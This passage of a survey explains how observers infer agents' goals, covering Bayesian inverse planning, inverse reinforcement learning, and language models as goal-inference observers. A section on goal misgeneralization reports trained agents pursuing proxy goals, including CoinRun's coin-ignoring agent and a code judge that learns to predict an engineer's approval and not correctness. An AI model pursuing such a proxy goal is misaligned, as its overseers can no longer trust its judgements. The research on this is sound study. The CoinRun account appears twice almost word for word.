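No version was best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer the kind of goal that best explains what they've seen, and in each experiment the model that best explained the aliens' movements also matched people's judgments best. The best-fitting β varied too. It was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The low value in the second experiment may be partly due to the instructions, which said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. It would therefore be a mistake for a designer to treat β as a constant of human psychology.

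These are very high correlations for psychology, but the task was easy to model. The experimenters told people that the dots had goals and, in the first two experiments, marked the possible goals on the map. The ratings were also averages, which can fit a model well even if individuals reason differently.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The maze experiments used a model in which the agent could see everything the observer could. This assumption fails for anyone who has to search, such as the guest who opens four cupboards looking for tea.

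*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from the office door. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be there. A model limited to the trucks in the scene can't produce this inference, because the Mexican truck isn't on campus.

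The 2017 model adds what the student sees and believes. For a single step, the calculation is

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | V, B₀) · P(V | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, V is the student's view of it, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after looking, D is what he wants, and A is his action. Read from the last term to the first, the right-hand side describes an observer who starts with a prior over situations, beliefs and desires, then asks what the student would see, how that would change his beliefs, and what he would do next. A Boltzmann policy gives the probability of the action.

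Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in scenarios like this one. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw a path but not the food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. They knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. When the agent looked at the north spot, walked on until he could see the west spot, then went back north to eat, people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west but closed. If the west spot had held the Colombian cart, he would have gone on to look for Afghan food in the east.

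Baker and colleagues compared the full model with one in which the agent always knows where everything is, one in which walking takes no effort, and a formula that combines movement cues using fitted weights.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
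| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The two cut-down models were worse than the full model at predicting people's ratings of desires as well as beliefs. This is good evidence that people infer the two together, since a wrong assumption about what someone knows leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. The movement cues matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but they needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, and they were much worse at everything else.

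The comparison for the first experiment left out 5 of the 78 scenarios because they didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent. The published correlations are therefore weak evidence of how people interpret behaviour that doesn't make sense, which is where a model based on rationality is most likely to fail.

### Agents that plan a little at a time

The Boltzmann policy allows for slips, so one wasted step doesn't rule out a goal as it did in Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test. But it assumes that the agent has worked out the value of every action and only occasionally picks the wrong one. People make a different kind of mistake when they don't think far enough ahead. Someone who takes one step out of the door and turns back for their keys may just have slipped, but if they walk all the way to the bus stop first, each step made sense under a plan that overlooked the keys.

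The assumption also requires the observer to solve the whole planning problem for every possible goal before watching anything. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) avoid both difficulties by assuming that the agent plans a little, acts, and then plans again.

Their main test is a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent searches through possible future states until it uses up a limited search budget, which varies at random. It tends to explore states that look promising:

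P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s, G) / γ)

Here f is the cost of getting to state s plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. If γ is 2, the agent is about 37% as likely to explore a state that looks 2 steps worse than another. The estimate might count squares and ignore locked doors, so the agent can walk towards a gem behind a door it has no key for. When the search budget runs out, the agent follows the partial plan it has found. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or when something unexpected happens.

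The observer's algorithm is Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. It works as follows:

1. The observer creates a set of guesses about the agent. Each guess has a goal drawn from the prior, an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. When a new observation is due, the observer checks whether each guess already has a plan for this moment. If it doesn't, the observer runs the limited search to extend it.
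3. The observer multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the new observation if that guess were right.
4. If a few guesses come to hold most of the weight, the observer drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It can then vary the copies, either by trying a goal close to the agent's current state or by replanning from the point where a guess stopped matching the trace. A statistical test decides whether to keep each change.
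5. To get a goal's probability, the observer adds up the weights of all the guesses with that goal and divides by the total.

For example, if the weights of all the guesses add up to 10 and the guesses in which the red gem is the goal account for 6, the red gem has a probability of 60%. The observer saves time because most guesses already include a plan for the next few steps.

In a pilot study with eight people and ten traces, SIPS's estimates correlated with human judgements at 0.89. The correlation for the comparison method, based on a Boltzmann policy, was 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the traces in advance to help it plan. In one trace, the agent picked up a key, then turned back to fetch another that it needed for the blue gem. People's judgements and SIPS's estimates both shifted to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann method still gave the yellow gem a high probability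 because it treated the walk back as noise.

SIPS also needed much less preparation time. In the gem maze it took about 3 seconds, compared with 150 seconds for the method that had seen the traces in advance and 3,326 seconds for one that hadn't. Three quarters of the way through a trace, SIPS ranked the true gem first in 74% of cases. The method that had seen the traces did so in 80%, and the one that hadn't did no better than chance.

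The researchers generated the inefficient traces in this test with the same kind of agent that SIPS assumes, which gave SIPS an advantage. But it still did fairly well on traces from five human players, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in a word-building game with five possible words.

### Recognising a goal after the agent has ruined it

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested a harder case, in which the agent makes its own goal impossible. In one gem maze, the agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It should collect more keys first, but it uses its only key on the first door and then gets stuck at the second.

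The 18 people whose answers the researchers analysed recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. But the Boltzmann model's probability for the red gem fell at that moment, and its probability for the yellow gem, the only one the agent could now reach without a key, rose. The model assumes that the agent has worked out the value of every action, and such an agent would have known that opening the door would put the red gem out of reach. The mistake therefore counted as evidence that the agent didn't want the red gem.

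Planner-based cost scores have the same problem. No plan that reaches the red gem includes the agent's actions, so there is no cost to compare. SIPS can handle this case because it allows for short-sighted agents, and a short-sighted agent might well open the door.

Alanqary and colleagues extended the SIPS agent so that it could also slip when acting or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In a word-building game, an agent that wanted to spell "pear" stacked the letters as "paer". People recognised the misspelling, but the Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely, because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The extended model's inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.87 in the gem maze and at 0.86 in the word game, the latter based on the answers of 27 people.

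The extra detail didn't always help. Simpler models did slightly better on traces where the agent only made slips, and the Boltzmann model did well on short-sighted plans in the word game. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because the agent corrected those mistakes within a move or two, so they looked like noise. Participants asked about mistakes in the word game noticed 70% of them but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time, so people can apparently allow for a mistake without being able to say what it was.

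### Goals that aren't on the list

All these models choose from a set of goals that a researcher has specified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people can pursue infinitely many goals, and suggest generating them from a grammar, a set of rules for building complicated goals out of simple parts.

An observer with a grammar can't test every goal, but can use the trace to propose a few and test those with inverse planning. Suppose an agent is building a word from the bottom up and has stacked E on A on R. The observer might propose "ear", "pear", "bear" and "year". If the agent earlier moved another block to get at the B, "bear" becomes much more likely, because that effort would have been wasted on the other words. SIPS already does something similar when it tries a new goal close to the agent's current state, but it draws that goal from a fixed list. The approach still depends on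 the observer proposing the right goal.

A proposed goal can also fit the behaviour too well. Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that an observer can explain any path perfectly by inventing enough stops along the way. If someone takes an odd turn on the way home, perhaps they wanted to visit that exact street corner. Under Bayes' rule, giving complicated goals a lower prior reduces this risk.

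Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the colleague regularly stops at a shop on a side street. Someone who does would take the side street on 50% of days, and someone who is just going home would take it on 5%. After seeing the colleague take it once, the observer should raise the probability that the colleague regularly stops at the shop to about 9%. If the colleague takes it again the next day, the probability rises to about 50%, and after a third day it is about 91%.

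The participants in the third maze experiment reasoned in much the same way. The map didn't mark any stops, but they inferred one when an alien kept passing through the same square, especially if that took it far out of its way. They didn't infer a stop when the route bent because of a wall.

### Helping and hindering

Some goals are about other agents. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) apply inverse planning to these social goals, using a Markov decision problem with multiple agents. They note that even young infants can tell when one character is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box.

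A model can represent helping and hindering by making one agent's reward depend on whether the other gets what it wants. When the other succeeds, a helper's reward goes up and a hinderer's goes down. The observer then has to infer both agents' goals, because the same action can help or hinder depending on what the other agent is trying to do. Suppose one person pushes a chair across a doorway while another walks towards it. This looks like hindering if the second person wants to leave the room, but like helping if they want somewhere to sit. The observer also has to consider what the first person believed about the second, since someone who gets in the way by mistake isn't trying to hinder anyone.

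### Seeing purpose where there is none

The main objection to using human judgement as a standard is that people see purpose in things that don't have any. Nearly everyone attributed motives to Heider and Simmel's triangles, which were pieces of cardboard. Baker and colleagues' 2009 paper cites research in which adults described moving shapes in terms of mental states even after the experimenters told them not to.

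The 1944 evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Heider and Simmel arranged the film's scenes themselves, and in their own description the triangles "fight" and one of them "wins", so the viewers may have recognised the planned story. A third group, of 44 students, saw the film backwards, which gave it a plot nobody had planned, and all but two still described human actions. Their stories varied much more, including one about a prisoner and an executioner and another about parents arguing over a child. But the questions for this group included "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", which more or less prompted a human story.

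People can also tell a story about a triangle without believing it. One student wrote about "lovers in the two-dimensional world" and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation, so she was presumably joking.

A better reply is that inverse planning doesn't have to assume everything has a goal. Baker and colleagues proposed adding explanations without goals, such as the wind or a mechanical process, and comparing them with explanations that involve goals. Suppose a leaf blows across a yard and stops at the gate, and this path is five times as likely for something that wanted to reach the gate as for something blown by the wind. An observer who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the leaf has goals should still only end up at about 1 in 2,000. An observer who only considers goals would have to conclude that the leaf wanted something. In 2009 this extension was still work in progress,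 and the maze experiments didn't test it because the participants already knew the dots were supposed to be intelligent.

People may also overestimate how rational other people are. The 2017 paper argues that humans probably plan well when walking to get food, so an observer who assumes good planning will usually be right. But the same observer may make that assumption about decisions that people make badly, such as choices between gambles. In those cases, a model could closely match observers' judgements and still be wrong about what the person they observed wanted.

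## What behaviour alone cannot settle

The methods so far choose from a list of possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function that explains what the agent does. This allows for goals that nobody thought of in advance, and for agents that want several things to different degrees. However, many different reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which one is correct.

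### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the basic problem. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best policy, and the inverse problem starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. Suppose the observer knows the agent's whole policy π, with no gaps, and knows that it is the best possible one. A reward function then explains the policy if and only if

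Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent would collect by taking action a in state s and then going back to its usual policy, with later rewards counting for less. The agent never gains by departing from that policy.

Infinitely many reward functions can meet this condition. The most extreme is a constant one, such as a function that makes every state worth 0, because both sides of the inequality are then 0 whatever the agent does. Someone who doesn't care about anything loses nothing by making tea every morning, so complete indifference explains the behaviour as well as a love of tea does.

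An agent behaves the same whatever units its rewards are measured in. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that an agent whose four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves just like one whose states are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare this to counting money in dollars or cents.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead allows for mistakes. It assumes that

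P(trace | R) ∝ exp(R(trace))

where R(trace) is the total reward along the trace. A trace worth 8 is then about seven times as likely as one worth 6. This is the same idea as the Boltzmann policy, applied to whole traces. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version of it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

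The maximum-entropy method can rule out a constant reward, because an agent with that reward would act at random, whereas someone who makes tea every morning is acting consistently. But it can't distinguish an agent with strong desires from one that chooses carefully, because rescaling the rewards has the same effect on behaviour as changing β.

### A worked case: reward shaping

Some changes to a reward function change what the agent seems to enjoy but not what it does. For example, a person might gain 10 from a cup of tea and lose 1 for each step of making it. We can give each state a "potential", in this case 5 for having boiled water and 0 for every other state. We then add to each step's reward the potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves.

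| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle | −1 | 4 |
| Make tea with the water | 9 | 4 |
| Pour the water away | −1 | −6 |

In both columns, boiling the kettle and making tea totals 8, while boiling the kettle and pouring the water away totals −2, so the person should make tea in either case. But in the first column the person puts up with boiling the kettle, and in the second they enjoy it as much as making the tea.

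In general, the shaped reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less (it is 1 in the example). Whatever the person gains on entering a state, they give back on leaving it, so the additions cancel out along any route, as long as every possible end point has the same potential. Engineers use this to give a learning program hints along the way, and Ng, Harada and Russell analysed it in a 1999 paper.

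The cancellation doesn't depend on the layout of the kitchen, so observing the person in other kitchens won't reveal which column is right. This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to predict what the person will do, but it means the observer can't rely on the numbers to judge which steps the person enjoys.

### Choosing the environments

Other ambiguities matter more, because the competing reward functions predict different behaviour in other environments. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x goes that way. An observer can't tell which, however long they watch the agent in this maze. But if someone moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the agent goes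 to y, the observer learns that it values y and gets some idea how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can build any environment they like, using the same states, needs surprisingly few. The procedure has two stages:

1. The observer offers the agent straight choices between pairs of states. This works like a knockout tournament, with many matches in each environment, and it finds the state the agent values most. A second tournament finds the one it values least.
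2. For each remaining state, the observer offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 70%, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer adjusts the odds for all the states at once, halving the uncertainty each time.

For 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

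Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also simulated an observer who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where the most valuable square was worth 10. When they tried standard methods on many single mazes, even the best estimate was typically wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity remains even when a person actively tries to show a machine what they want, if the two only ever work in one environment.

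The proof that a few environments are enough assumes that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out shaping. It also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which people don't do.

### Separating goals from rationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They divide the agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

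Suppose someone who is offered tea or coffee always takes tea. Here are four explanations:

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Tea −1, coffee 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Tea 0, coffee 0 | Takes tea regardless of value |
| 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else | Takes the option with the highest value |

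All four fit perfectly. The reversal in the second row works for any agent, however complicated. If the observer reverses the sign of every reward and reverses the planner, so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the behaviour stays the same in every environment. The third row can be adapted to any reward function, because a planner that ignores rewards produces the same behaviour whatever they are.

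These explanations make the same predictions, so the choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the person will drink, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help. A host who believes the first row should buy more tea, and a host who believes the second should throw it out. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour would make the helper fall short by at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

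### Why simplicity isn't enough

The second row of the table seems absurd, and a natural response is that observers should prefer simpler explanations. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. A common way to turn this length into a prior is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so 10 extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

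Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help rule out the possibility that someone who picks tea hates it and chooses badly. Reversing both the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how they choose) takes little more than two minus signs, so this explanation is almost exactly as simple as the explanation that they like tea and choose well.

The third and fourth rows may even be simpler than the truth. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The explanation that a person does what they do and wants nothing adds perhaps one line to that program. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. For example, psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security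 number, can affect how much they will pay for something. A full account of a person's goals and biases would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The point about minus signs is hard to dispute, but the claim that a realistic explanation must be longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If there were a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour, people would presumably agree more.

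The measure also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would need to know it first. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

### Assumptions that help, and assumptions that mislead

People judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn purely by observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue one.

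Even a weak assumption of this kind can be very useful. If people choose what they value more often than what they don't, the person who always takes tea doesn't hate it. The Boltzmann policy includes this assumption whenever β is greater than 0. The observer could also study how someone plans in a task where the reward is known, such as a game played for money, and assume they plan the same way elsewhere.

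A wrong assumption can make an observer very confident of something false. Suppose a man is trying to give up biscuits and gives in ten evenings in a row. The observer assumes that someone who wants to stop gives in on 20% of evenings, that someone who doesn't want to stop gives in on 80%, and that each evening is independent. Under these assumptions, the evidence favours "doesn't want to stop" by about a million to one. Random slips would average out over time, but a craving that returns every evening does not, so more evidence makes the observer's error worse.

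Armstrong and Mindermann cite work on this problem by Evans and colleagues, who model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer them together with the preferences. This still requires someone to have thought of the right bias. Skalse and Abate study the general problem of an observer with the wrong model of the agent in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

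### When the observer doesn't know what the agent believes

An observer who doesn't know what someone believes may also be unable to infer their goal. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he has them. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her choice is rational under either explanation, but the goals are opposite.

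*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much uncertainty remains when only the agent's beliefs are unknown. An observer has watched the agent in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and assumes that it always takes the action it believes is best.

The agent's beliefs are represented by a world model, which describes what causes what. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is "grounded" in the familiar environment, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the results of each decision there. This is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. They define two levels of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the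 observer can rule out all but one. With only two possible decisions, the two levels are the same.

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is simplified to either 0 or 1. Hospitals now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models the system might have. Each of the five groups makes up 20% of patients, and nobody can observe which group a patient belongs to.

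| Group | Usual blood pressure | Treatment that usually works | Works at blood pressure 1, model A | Works at blood pressure 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Either | Either | Either |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| **Success rate, treatment 0** | | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0.8** |
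| **Success rate, treatment 1** | | **0.6** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

In the familiar environment, the two models make the same predictions, and a system with either one would choose treatment 1. When the second drug holds the patients' blood pressure at 1, a system with model A would still choose treatment 1, but a system with model B would switch to treatment 0. Watching the system treat more ordinary patients wouldn't show which model it has, because both models fit all that data perfectly.

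The models agree about groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is 1 with or without the drug. They disagree about the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen how these patients respond when their blood pressure is 1.

By the main theorem, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if the highest success rate that the data allow for it is below the lowest rate they allow for some other decision. Treatment 1 works for all of the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already 1, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Either treatment might work for anywhere from none to all of the other 60%, so the success rate is between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

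The system would be easier to predict if more patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Suppose 90% of patients did, and that the patients in this group for whom treatment 1 worked made up 80% of all patients, while those for whom treatment 0 worked made up 30%. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 80% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 40%, so the observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1.

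Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. They also prove that behaviour can't show whether an AI system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with a belief that the decisions are perfectly fair in this sense.

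These worst-case results allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer with reason to think model A more natural than model B could still reasonably guess the system's choice, but that reason would have to come from something other than the system's behaviour.

The assumptions are also generous, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. In the medical example, the data are consistent with the system believing that treatment 1 is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0. If the system's beliefs about the familiar environment can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the range widens to between 0.55 worse and 0.88 better.

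Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned to pursue something slightly different from recovery, and they can still set limits if the two goals are closely related. But Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this condition excludes goals that match the intended one during training and diverge from it later.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

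Trained agents do sometimes learn goals of this kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs through a level, dodging enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

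The agent still dodged obstacles well, so it hadn't stopped working. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The term applies only if the agent is pursuing some goal, and researchers have separate ways of measuring whether it is.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. The layout varied between training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved in testing, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. An observer of the training levels couldn't have predicted this, because "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in all of them. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to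 go for it.

The new behaviour could be described as either "go right" or "go to the wall at the end of the level". To find out which description was better, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The researchers also looked at the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and whether or not there was a coin made no noticeable difference. Someone who relied on these estimates would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, although its behaviour showed otherwise. Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily reveal its goal, because different parts can suggest different goals.

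In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

Other researchers have reduced the problem, mostly by training agents in situations that separate the possible goals:

- Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level. The agent then learned to find coins anywhere.
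- *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on levels with the coin elsewhere, although it received no reward information there.
- *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that automatically choosing the training environments also helps.

The agent's training history can also help predict what it will do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to fetch one object, and others learned to fetch one and then another. The researchers then tested which object each agent chose from each of 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen in training.

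The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, with a single score for each object, correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on a second object also kept some of their preference for the first. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted it only to agents trained on one object, and it also worked for agents trained on two.

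These results come from one kind of neural network in one kind of maze and may not apply elsewhere. For example, Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the object of the right colour.

Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one with the wrong goal. Their example is a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if a human engineer labels every training example correctly, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct. The two goals lead to different judgements only when the code contains a mistake that the engineer would miss.

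The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. The agents' preferences for certain colours and shapes suggest that real training methods favour some goals over others. Researchers may therefore be able to predict which goal an agent will learn, but only by studying the training method as well as the agent's behaviour.

### What other evidence can rule out

Different kinds of evidence rule out different explanations:

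| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More environments | Goals that would have led to different choices there | Shaping, and a reversed goal with a reversed planner |
| Interventions | Explanations that fit only because two things always occurred together | Anything the observer didn't think to separate |
| Known beliefs | Goals that make sense only if the agent believed something else | Whether the agent chooses well or badly |
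| Known limits of ability | Explanations that treat an unavoidable failure as deliberate | What the agent wants when several goals are within its ability |

New environments are most useful when they help an observer distinguish between possible goals. While the coin stayed at the end of each CoinRun level, an observer could not tell, even from thousands of new levels, whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level. Bellot and colleagues show that when an agent is grounded in several environments, the observer can combine the data from them to narrow the range of choices the agent might make.

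An intervention deliberately separates two things, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin and let the agent pass through the wall. In the medical example, observers could give a few patients the second drug and see which treatment the system chose. They would learn more from this than from watching any number of patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, because those patients may differ from the others in ways that also affect recovery. Researchers run similar tests on language-model agents by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

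Knowing what Alice believed would settle the poker example. If someone had shown her Bob's cards before she matched his bet, the observer would know whether she expected to win. Partial knowledge can help too. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can make better predictions if both the observer and the agent know that certain hidden factors don't affect both blood pressure and recovery.

Knowing the limits of someone's ability helps distinguish failure from intent. Suppose a chess player loses her queen to a trap that takes five moves to work. If she can only think two moves ahead, losing the queen is almost no evidence of whether she wanted to win. If she normally spots such traps easily, she may have lost it on purpose. But an observer can judge her ability only from games she was trying to win, and to identify those games, they already have to know something about what she wanted.

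## Language models as observers

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal, because no one could learn them from behaviour alone. Language models may have picked up many of these assumptions from text, since people write a great deal about what they want and how they try to get it. For example, a language model can connect a kettle and a tin with tea without using a plan library.

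When a language model is the observer, the designer no longer has to write a model of the environment. The goals can be ordinary sentences, and the language model can propose them itself. Most planner-based methods start by giving every goal the same prior probability, but a language model's prior comes from its training text. That prior reflects what people in general tend to want, so it may be wrong for a household with unusual habits.

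A language model can also give the right answer without relying much on the trace. When someone fetches a kettle, a cup and a tin, an observer who weighs the evidence will answer "tea", and so will one who only recalls what people usually do in kitchens. If the person then puts the tin into a cardboard box, only the first observer will change the answer to "packing".

### Planning problems without a planner

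Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models on the kind of problem that planner-based methods solve. Each prompt described the possible actions in a formal planning language, then gave the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language models therefore had a written description of the environment, but no planner. The test was zero-shot, meaning they also had no worked examples and no training for the task. They had to score every goal, list the goals tied for the highest score, and then explain their reasoning.

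The problems came from four domains. Blocks World involves stacking lettered blocks and had about 20 candidate goals per problem. Campus had short plans and only two candidate goals. Driverlog (delivering packages by truck) and Dock-Worker Robots (moving containers round a port) had about seven each, and full plans in Dock-Worker Robots averaged 52 actions. The models received between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions, and the missing actions could be anywhere in the trace. An answer counted as correct if the model's list of goals included the true one.

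| Accuracy by share of the trace seen | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments. GPT-4o did about as well with a tenth of the trace as with all of it. Qwen's scores mostly reflect broken output. It often returned nothing, and one of its answers was just "You put x on table."

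The 10% column overstates how well the language models did, because an observer could score 100% by returning every candidate goal. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the chance that a goal picked at random from those returned is the right one.

| | Goals returned at 10% | Precision at 10% | Goals returned at 100% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 1.3 | 39% | 1.2 | 89% |
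| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 28% | 1.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 15% | 1.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 16% | 1.8 | 32% |

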